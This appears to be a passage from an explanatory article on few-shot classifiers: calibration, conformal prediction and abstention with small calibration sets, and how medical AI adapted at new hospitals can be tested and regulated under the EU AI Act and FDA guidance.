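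Lafargue and colleagues had reached a less favourable view of fine-tuning. They compared it with logistic regression and prototypes on the same features in 36 paired tests. Fine-tuning did clearly better in four and clearly worse in fourteen. They caution that the result depends on their hyperparameters. That may be why the two studies disagree, because Luo and colleagues averaged over many settings, which reduced the effect of a bad one. Someone who can do only one training run and has no validation data can't average in this way, and a linear probe or plain prototypes would leave her fewer settings to get wrong.

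## Confidence and abstention with little calibration data

A classifier that is right only 70% of the time can still save work if it abstains on the cases it would probably get wrong. Suppose the biologist's camera takes 1,000 photographs of beetles. The classifier names the species in 600 of them, with 95% accuracy, and passes the other 400 to her, because it would have got only about a third of those right. She labels 400 photographs instead of 1,000, and 30 errors remain.

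To decide when to abstain, the program needs a number that separates the classifier's correct answers from its errors. The obvious candidate is the probability the classifier assigns to its answer. A classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 90%. Calibration alone is not enough. A classifier that assigns 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't distinguish its errors from its correct answers.

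A classifier trained on few examples often gives wrong probabilities. In the earlier prototype example, one stray photograph changed the answer and pushed the new answer's probability above 0.9999. The softmax formula treats the prototypes as exact, so its probabilities don't reflect the uncertainty from averaging only two pictures.

### Measured confidence after few-shot learning

Language models that learn from examples in the prompt tend to be overconfident. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, 2026) measured this on eight classification tasks, including medical exam questions, toxic comments and decisions about when to use a software tool. The table gives the calibration error for randomly chosen examples, which is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points. The Gemini figures cover only four of the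 tasks.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.9 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

Adding examples to the prompt usually raised accuracy but improved calibration only slightly. Choosing the examples most similar to the question helped more, reducing Phi-4-mini's error from 25.7 to 18.3. The only commercial model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, so these figures may not apply to newer ones.

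Both corrections use the labelled examples in the prompt as a small test. The language model reads them in order, so it can predict each label before seeing it. Temperature scaling multiplies or divides all the model's raw scores by one number, chosen to make its confidence fit these predictions best. Dhar and colleagues' CalibFormer is a small network that reads the sequence of confidences and right and wrong predictions, then estimates the probability that the next answer is right. They trained it on three other language models and ten other tasks. It can make a well-calibrated model slightly worse. On one set of product reviews, it raised Qwen's error from 4.9 to 5.4. There is also no proof that it will work on a new task.

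Image models have similar problems. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined versions of CLIP that replace the written prompt with input vectors trained on 16 photographs per class. On classes absent from those photographs, calibration error was 12.45 points for the CoOp method and 5.76 for MaPLe, mostly from overconfidence. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) reports that another method, KgCoOp, is underconfident on the classes it was trained on. Lowering confidence across all methods and classes would therefore reduce the overconfidence of CoOp and MaPLe on new classes but worsen KgCoOp's underconfidence on its training classes. CLIP is fairly well calibrated before adaptation, so few-shot training seems to cause much of the error.

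### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction does not need calibrated probabilities. It returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It requires a calibration set, meaning labelled examples kept out of training. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the usual version, which would have four steps for the biologist:

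1. Train the classifier and choose a score for how badly a photograph fits a species, such as its distance from the species' prototype.
2. Compute this score for each of the n calibration photographs, using its true species.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new photograph, return every species whose score is no higher than the threshold.

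With 39 calibration photographs, the threshold is the 38th smallest score. If that score is 0.62 and a new photograph is 0.41 from one species, 0.58 from another and at least 0.70 from the rest, the program returns the first two species.

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent random draws from the same source meet this condition. If the score of the new photograph's true species is then ranked together with the 39 calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 40 positions. It falls within the threshold if it is among the lowest 38, which has a probability of 38/40, or 95%.

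This argument works for any classifier, however bad. Better pre-training makes the sets smaller but does not reduce the number of calibration examples the guarantee requires.

The biologist could let the program act on its own when the set contains one species and have it ask her otherwise. But the 95% applies to all photographs together, and accuracy may be lower on those with a one-species set. Suppose half of the photographs get a set of all twenty species and the other half get a set of one. The sets of twenty always include the right species, so all the errors fall in the other half, where the error rate can be 10%.

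### Nineteen examples

With 18 calibration examples, the threshold for a 95% guarantee is the score at position 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, rounded up to 19. There are only 18 scores, so the program has to return every label. A useful 95% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 examples. In general, an allowed error rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 examples, which is 9 for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee.

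Even with enough examples, the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets that the user might have drawn, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. The biologist has only one. Her coverage, the share of new photographs whose set contains the right species, depends on which calibration photographs she happened to get. With 19 of them, the threshold is the highest score. Coverage is below c only if all 19 scores fall in the lowest fraction c of possible scores, so

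P(coverage < c) = c¹⁹

Setting this probability to 0.05 gives c = 0.854, so true coverage is below about 85% one time in twenty. The bound for a perfect score on 19 tests is the same, because none of the 19 calibration examples exceeds the threshold.

For larger calibration sets, coverage follows a beta distribution, which gives these limits for a 95% guarantee:

| Calibration examples | Threshold | Coverage falls below this one time in twenty |
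|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest score | 85.4% |
| 39 | Second highest | 88.4% |
| 99 | Fifth highest | 91.0% |
| 999 | Fiftieth highest | 93.8% |

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) argues that this spread makes the standard guarantee a poor indication of actual coverage when the calibration set is small, and proposes a different choice of quantile. Using the highest calibration score as the threshold and collecting more examples gives a stronger guarantee. With 59 calibration examples, coverage is at least 95% in 95% of draws of the calibration set, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The higher threshold also produces larger prediction sets.

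An overall guarantee can also hide a complete failure on one class. If a species makes up 3% of the beetles, the program could miss it every time and still reach 95% coverage overall. To guarantee 95% for each species, the program has to compute a separate threshold for each one from at least 19 calibration photographs, or 380 for twenty species. Even then, there is a 64% chance that coverage is below 85% for at least one of the twenty. With only five calibration photographs of a species, the highest coverage the program can guarantee while still being able to exclude any label is 5/6, or about 83%.

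The biologist has no photographs to set aside, but some methods use the same ones for training and calibration. In full conformal prediction, the program adds a new photograph to the support set under each possible name in turn, retrains the classifier, and keeps the name unless the photograph fits it unusually badly. This takes twenty rounds of training for every new photograph. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reduces the computation by keeping the network fixed and training only on its features.

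Cross-validation is another option. In the version that Park, Cohen and Simeone (2022), in *Few-Shot Calibration of Set Predictors via Meta-Learned Cross-Validation-Based Conformal Prediction*, use, a classifier trained without a given photograph computes that photograph's score. With N examples in K groups, the allowed error rate must be at least

1/(N + 1) + (1 − K/N)/(K + 1)

With a hundred photographs in five groups, the minimum error rate is 16.8%, so the program can guarantee at most 83% coverage. Leaving out one photograph at a time lowers the minimum to 1% but requires a hundred rounds of training.

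With either method, a hundred photographs are enough for a 95% overall guarantee if they are exchangeable with the new ones. The biologist's photographs probably aren't, because she has five of each species, while some species in her valley are surely more common than others.

### Hyperdimensional classifiers that can abstain

An ordinary hyperdimensional classifier names the most similar class even when every similarity is weak. Converting the similarities into probabilities that add up to one does not fix this, because an input equally similar to two classes gets 50% for each, whether it closely resembles both or neither.

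Liang, Poursiami and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalHDC*, combined these classifiers with conformal prediction. Their score for class y is

score(y) = −(s_y / Σ s_j) × s_y

Here s_y is the input's similarity to class y, scaled so that it cannot be negative, and the sum covers all classes. The ratio in brackets compares the class with the others, and the second factor measures how well the input fits the class at all. Lower scores mean a better fit.

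Suppose there are two classes. A familiar input has similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to them, so the ratio for the first class is 0.6 and its score is −0.54. An unfamiliar input with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 has the same ratio but a score of −0.36. With a threshold of −0.45, the program accepts the first class for the familiar input and returns an empty set for the unfamiliar one. It treats an empty set as an abstention.

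Liang and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, written samples of European languages, spoken letters and brain recordings from rats. They left some classes out of training to use as unfamiliar inputs, such as the digits 6 to 9 and the Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian texts. The table shows the results, including those for one of the five rats. The numbers of calibration examples are estimated from each dataset's size and the share set aside. To compare accuracy with the ordinary classifier, they reduced each set to its best-fitting label. The last column gives the probability that a random unfamiliar input fits worse than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

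| Data | Calibration examples | Target coverage | Measured coverage | Average set size | Accuracy: ordinary / new | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6,000 (15%) | 95% | 95.0% | 2.4 of 6 | 86.2% / 86.4% | 0.82 |
| Languages | 4,000 (22.5%) | 99% | 99.0% | 5.4 of 18 | 95.3% / 95.3% | 0.97 |
| Spoken letters | 2,500 (38%) | 98% | 98.0% | 5.3 of 22 | 88.9% / 88.3% | 0.78 |
| One rat | 240 (40%) | 80% | 79.1% | 2.8 of 4 | 64.0% / 59.6% | 0.99 |

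The method reached its target coverage almost exactly, but it used far more than 19 calibration examples, so these results don't show how well it would work with only a few.

In the brain experiment, electrodes recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, while rats smelled a sequence of odours. The program had to identify which of four odours a rat was smelling. Recordings of the same rats running along a track served as the unfamiliar inputs. The detection figure ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across the five rats, so running usually fitted the odour classes worse than real odour recordings did. But this figure measures only how well the scores rank the two kinds of recording. Liang and colleagues did not report how often the program abstained at its actual threshold, so we don't know how many running periods it would have labelled as odours.

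Similarity alone detected running about as well as the new score, but its label sets were slightly larger for most rats. On the digits, the ratio alone did better than the new score on both measures, with 1.8 labels per set and a detection figure of 0.87. On one rat, however, the ratio's detection figure was 0.14, far worse than guessing. The new score's main advantage is that it never failed this badly.

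Setting aside calibration data made the classifier less accurate on the small brain datasets, which had about 600 samples per rat. Averaged over the five rats, its accuracy was 3.5 points lower than that of an ordinary classifier trained on both the training and calibration data. About 2 points of the drop came from training on fewer samples, and the rest came from the new method.

The brain samples may also not be exchangeable with recordings from new trials. Liang and colleagues cut five overlapping windows from each trial and treated them as independent. If windows from one trial ended up in both the calibration and test sets, the measured coverage would be little evidence of coverage on a new trial.

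### Borrowing calibration from other tasks

A user with too few calibration examples for a new task may have plenty from related tasks. In *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021) used some of the related tasks to train two networks. One computes the features for prototypes, and the other predicts the threshold for a new task from its few labelled examples. They then measured the error in the predicted thresholds on the remaining related tasks and added a correction large enough to give the desired coverage on average.

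They tested this on tasks with ten classes and 16 examples of each, with separate thresholds for each class. The table gives the average number of labels per set for images from miniImageNet and for sentences in which the program had to identify the relation between two named things.

| Guarantee | Images, ordinary | Images, borrowed | Sentences, ordinary | Sentences, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
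| 95% | 10.00 | 3.80 | 10.00 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 4.22 | 2.85 | 1.84 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 2.38 | 1.89 | 1.25 | 1.12 |

At 95%, the ordinary method needs at least 19 examples per class. It had only 16, so it returned all ten labels. At 90% it needs only nine, and the advantage of borrowing is much smaller.

Borrowing from earlier tasks also assumes that the new task is exchangeable with them, as if all the tasks had been drawn at random from the same collection. The guarantee is also an average over tasks. Coverage of 99% on half of the tasks and 91% on the other half would satisfy it, and a user would not know which half her task was in. *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* (2022) points out that the guarantee also does not control the error due to the particular few examples the user has of the new task.

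The biologist could borrow from other groups of twenty insect species, but her task is unlikely to resemble a random draw, since she is training a classifier because existing software does not cover her beetle. People often turn to few-shot learning because their task is unusual.

Park and colleagues keep a guarantee for each task by using earlier tasks only to choose settings that tend to make the prediction sets small. They compute the threshold from the new task's own examples by cross-validation. If the new task is unlike the earlier ones, the sets may be larger, but the guarantee still holds. However, their method needs at least 19 examples from the new task for a 95% guarantee, while Fisch and colleagues' method can work with fewer.

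### When the new data differ

None of these guarantees holds under an arbitrary distribution shift. Suppose the scores of museum photographs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.95. Coverage falls to 85% if every score rises by 0.1 on photographs taken in the field, and to 45% if every score rises by 0.5. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that coverage also need not follow the beta distribution under a shift, so the limits in the table for 19 to 999 examples no longer apply.

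A change in how common each species is does less harm if each species has its own threshold. The guarantee for each species then holds whatever the proportions, as long as photographs of that species look as they did before. With a single threshold for all species, the overall guarantee can fail, because a species that the program often misses may become more common.

Fisch and colleagues' guarantee can fail if the new task differs from the earlier ones or if the task's later inputs differ from its labelled examples. Park and colleagues' guarantee can fail only for the second reason. CalibFormer offers no guarantee, and its estimates depend on the model's right and wrong answers to the examples in the prompt, which are poor evidence about questions of a different kind.

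Abstention gives some protection when new inputs look unfamiliar, as the running rats did. But conformal prediction does not guarantee an empty set for a species outside the list, and a new species that closely resembles a known one will probably be mislabeled as the known one.

If the biologist moves her camera from the museum to the valley, she can restore the overall guarantee without retraining the classifier. She needs to label at least 19 photographs, drawn at random from those the camera takes in the valley, and compute a new threshold from them.

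## What safety-critical use has to demonstrate

If the biologist's software mislabels one beetle in twenty, she loses a little time. A hospital that uses similar software to look for cancer needs much stronger evidence. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, recommend a test set of at least several hundred cases, ideally thousands, that reflects the range of patients and stages of disease. They also recommend that the test cases match the patients on whom doctors will use the software, whereas researchers commonly test on a random part of the data they collected for training.

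Even tests of that size can be noisy. Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined eight medical-imaging competitions that each scored entries on two separate test sets. In five, the noise between an entry's two scores was larger than the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top 10%.

A large test set can also share a fault with the training data. In some collections of chest X-rays, pictures of a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors inserted to treat it. Software can score well by recognising the drain, which is not yet there when a doctor needs the diagnosis.

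### What is missing when labels are scarce

The table compares the evidence available with many labelled cases and with few. The limits on the error rate hold with 95% confidence.

| Evidence | Thousands of labelled cases | A few dozen | What could stand in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | At most 0.1% after 3,000 tests without an error | At most 6% after 50 tests without an error | Labelling more cases for testing alone |
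| Results by subgroup | Often hundreds of cases per group | A handful per group, or none | Choosing test cases by group, not at random |
| Rare, serious cases | Some turn up by chance | Usually none | Searching archives and other hospitals |
| Changed conditions | Data from several hospitals | Data from one place | A separate test at each new hospital |
| Monitoring after release | A precise starting accuracy to compare with | A vague one | Doctors checking a random sample of answers |

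Everything in the last column takes more labels or more of the doctors' time, and better pre-training does not replace any of it. Choosing test cases by group is probably the improvement that adds the least work. A hospital with 50 confirmed melanomas in its archive can run the software on all of them and count the misses. To estimate overall accuracy, the hospital has to weight each group's result by how common that group is among its patients.

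Overall accuracy can hide the most dangerous errors. In *NeuroPlast*, the accuracy of a skin-lesion classifier trained on pictures from Vienna fell from 81.7% to 65.2% on pictures from Barcelona, while the share of melanomas it detected fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. A chest X-ray classifier in the same study, trained on images of children in Guangzhou, still detected 99.4% of pneumonias in images from Qatar and Bangladesh, but it also reported pneumonia in 41% of normal images.

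A model's performance can fall slightly or sharply when it is tested at another institution. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies, all of which found lower performance on outside data. In one, accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%. In another, specificity fell from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered ran such a test.

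Monitoring is harder after a small test because the starting accuracy is uncertain. If a system got 45 of 50 test cases right before release, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. Doctors who later find that it is right 80% of the time can't tell whether it has got worse. *TRIAGE* recommends reporting results separately for each site and repeating tests over time, since equipment, clinical practice and the frequency of diseases change.

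### A cancer classifier at a second hospital

In *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions*, Nomiya, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tested a transferred model at a new hospital. The model classifies growths in the bowel from endoscope pictures. They took a network pre-trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on 210 lesions from a hospital in Sendai, Japan, and tested three versions on 402 lesions from a university hospital in Hirosaki.

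The program cuts each picture into overlapping squares and classifies each one as background or one of four kinds of growth. Dysplasia is abnormal tissue that is not yet invasive cancer. The table gives the percentage of squares in each class that the models labelled correctly. The last column is for new models that the researchers fine-tuned on Hirosaki's own lesions.

| Class | Hirosaki lesions | Sendai models | Hirosaki models |
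|---|---|---|---|
| Background | – | 89.6 | 95.7 |
| Low-grade dysplasia | 257 | 20.4 | 65.4 |
| High-grade dysplasia | 126 | 67.5 | 41.7 |
| Superficially invasive cancer | 11 | 3.6 | 17.5 |
| Deeply invasive cancer | 8 | 30.1 | 16.0 |
| All squares | 402 | 71.1 | 77.0 |

The Sendai models scored 71.1%, but a program that labelled every square "background" would have scored 65%, because 65% of the squares were background. The models were right on only 37% of the squares that showed a growth. They labelled about two-thirds of the squares from superficially invasive cancers as high-grade dysplasia.

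Local training raised overall accuracy by six points but worsened results for high-grade dysplasia and deeply invasive cancer. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the new models were better.

The study has hundreds of lesions, but for invasive cancer it is close to few-shot learning. The researchers trained each local model on two-thirds of the lesions and tested it on the rest, so it learned from about seven superficially invasive cancers and five deeply invasive ones. Hirosaki's 6,234 squares of deeply invasive cancer came from only eight lesions, and squares from one lesion resemble each other, so they are not 6,234 independent tests. Even if a model had classified all eight lesions correctly, the upper limit on its error rate for such lesions would have been 31%.

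Overlapping squares had also inflated the earlier results. The original tests in Sendai reported accuracies of 87.6% to 95.7% on squares, but they split the data into training and test sets by square rather than by lesion. Neighbouring squares share three-quarters of their area, so the models may have been tested on near-copies of their training data. Nomiya and colleagues therefore do not use the old figures to measure how much accuracy the models lost in the move.

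The two hospitals used the same endoscope models, but 21.1% of Sendai's pictures were highly magnified, compared with 0.8% of Hirosaki's. The researchers consider this one plausible cause of the poor transfer, along with lighting and the choice of pictures, but they did not test the causes separately.

A study of injury coding measures lost accuracy more cleanly. *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model* used BERT, a pre-trained language model, to assign injury codes to trauma patients. Accuracy was 89.7% on the study's own test set and 71.3% on 244 patients at an emergency centre in Chongqing. The error rate nearly tripled, though the paper describes the decrease in accuracy as slight. The Chongqing data contained 83 codes, so many probably had too few cases to check separately.

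### Dividing sixty labelled cases

Suppose a hospital can afford to have specialists label 60 cases, each from a different patient, and must divide them between learning and testing. The table gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate for several ways of dividing them.

| Learning | Testing | Limit after no errors | Limit after one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 30 | 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
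| 50 | 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 55 | 5 | 45% | 66% |

A system that learns well from 10 cases therefore makes validation easier, because it leaves 50 for testing. With a good prior, the hospital can choose the first row of the table instead of the last.

This helps only if ten cases are enough to produce a good classifier. A classifier with a true error rate of 1% has a 61% chance of completing 50 tests without an error, while one with a rate of 5% has an 8% chance. Still, even two errors in 50 tests would give an upper limit of 12% on the error rate, compared with 45% after five perfect tests. The hospital may reasonably accept a slightly less accurate classifier in exchange for knowing its error rate more precisely.

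If the hospital adjusts the settings to fix the errors, it can't claim the same limit from the same 50 cases. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call a similar problem in cross-validation "overfitting by observer" and cite an experiment in which such adjustments produced better-than-chance scores on random data.

Sixty cases are also too few for a serious condition that only some patients have. If one test patient in ten has it, 50 tests include about five such patients, and detecting all five only rules out miss rates above 45%. To rule out miss rates above about 6%, the system would have to detect the condition in 50 out of 50 patients who have it. To find those 50, the hospital would have to label about 500 random patients or search its records.

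Adapting a pre-trained model can take much less labelled data than training one from scratch. *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units* adapted a pre-trained model to measure episodes in which patients suddenly cannot keep walking. Across six outside groups, using more than about 50 minutes of labelled recordings did not improve the model's agreement with experts on how many episodes occurred. Models trained from scratch needed about 270 minutes and still agreed less well with the experts. A clinic with 270 labelled minutes could therefore adapt the model with 50 and test it on the other 220, using different patients for adaptation and testing.

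### Every adapted model needs its own test

The saving disappears if every hospital adapts the model separately. Twenty hospitals that each label 60 cases use 1,200 labels in total, and after a perfect score each can claim an error rate of at most 5.8% for its own version. If they pooled their labels, they could train one model on 600 cases and test it on the other 600. After a perfect score, they could claim an average error rate of at most 0.5%. That limit would apply to each hospital only if their patients and equipment were similar. Where these differ a lot, as between Sendai and Hirosaki, local adaptation may be worth the extra labels.

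Adaptation to individual users is even harder to test. The seizure detector of Burrello and colleagues learns some patients' patterns from one or two recorded seizures. To put an upper limit of 5.8% on the rate of missed seizures for one patient, doctors would have to wait for 50 more seizures and see the detector catch them all.

A hospital that updates its model has to test it again, because the earlier results came from a model that is no longer in use. It can sometimes reuse the old test cases, as long as nobody used them for training or to choose the update, and the patients and equipment have not changed. The same applies when someone replaces the examples in a language model's prompt, even though no weights change.

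The new test should also include any other setting where people still use the model. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* trained models on data from seven hospitals. Fine-tuning on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals consistently worsened results at academic hospitals. Fine-tuning a language model can also change its behaviour in areas far from the fine-tuning task.

A manufacturer that cannot test every adapted model could test the adaptation procedure. It would adapt the model at a random sample of hospitals, test each version thoroughly, and count the hospitals where the result was unacceptable. Each hospital counts as a single test. If there were no failures at 20 hospitals, the upper limit on the share of hospitals where the procedure fails would be 14%. Reducing that limit to 5% would take 59 hospitals with no failures. The limit is useful to the manufacturer,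 but a hospital outside the sample would not know whether its own version was acceptable.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has special requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, including some AI in medical devices. Under the current rules on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The data must also take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system.

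Article 10 sets no minimum number of cases, so it does not rule out learning from five examples. But developers must assess "the availability, quantity and suitability of the data sets that are needed" and identify gaps that prevent compliance. They may combine datasets to meet the standard, which would help a hospital with eight cases of deeply invasive cancer. If developers do not train a model, the quality requirements apply only to the testing data. A good prior may therefore reduce what a developer has to show about training data, but the testing data must be representative either way.

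Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Their accuracy "shall be declared in the accompanying instructions of use". The article does not specify what level is appropriate or how many tests a declared figure needs. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

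These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if they are later "subject to significant changes in their designs". It is unclear from that provision alone whether retraining at a new hospital is such a change.

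In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives guidance on planned changes to "Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions", the parts of a medical device's software that use AI. The plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). After clearance or approval, the manufacturer doesn't need a new marketing application for each change the plan covers (Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

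A plan for local adaptation might specify ten cases for learning and 50 for testing, and rule out release if the model makes more than one error. If the FDA accepted the plan, the manufacturer would not have to file a separate application for each hospital, but somebody would still have to label the 50 test cases at each one.

The rules for generative AI are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, not guidance, and asked for comments on "risk assessment, premarket evaluation, postmarket monitoring, and other topics" (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

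### Release in stages

A hospital that cannot gather enough test cases beforehand can collect them while it introduces the software. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence the FDA is considering. These include tests on past patients' data, shadow deployment, review by clinicians and, where warranted, a prospective study. In a shadow deployment, the software runs on new patients' data but its answers do not affect their care.

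This suits a system that learned from few examples, because ordinary work produces the local test cases it lacks. At 20 patients a day with confirmed diagnoses, a hospital would have 300 cases after 15 days, enough to put an upper bound of 1% on the software's error rate if it made no errors. The doctors should make their diagnoses before they see the software's answers, so that its mistakes don't affect the labels. If the results are good, the hospital can let doctors see the answers and check each one. Later, it can let the software handle routine cases and pass uncertain ones to a doctor.

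Staged release works much less well for rare, severe failures. Suppose the software makes a potentially fatal mistake in one patient in 10,000. A trial on 1,000 patients has only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen. To be confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 patients without a failure, which would take more than four years at 20 patients a day. A hundred hospitals using the same version could reach that number in 15 days. But if each hospital adapted its own version, each would again need more than four years to show that its version was that safe for its own patients.

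Supervision reduces the danger but is also hard to test. If doctors caught nine out of ten of these mistakes, one patient in 100,000 would be harmed. But doctors who have seen the software be right thousands of times may check it less carefully, and the mistakes are too rare to measure what share of them doctors catch. A mistake can also go unnoticed for years, for example if the software misses an early cancer and nobody looks at the picture again.

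According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. That seems reasonable for mistakes that doctors notice quickly and can correct, but monitoring would mostly detect rare fatal mistakes only after patients had been harmed.

A hospital can reduce that risk by allowing the software to add patients to the list for a second examination but not to remove them. A patient the software misses then still gets the usual care, provided that doctors keep looking as carefully as before.
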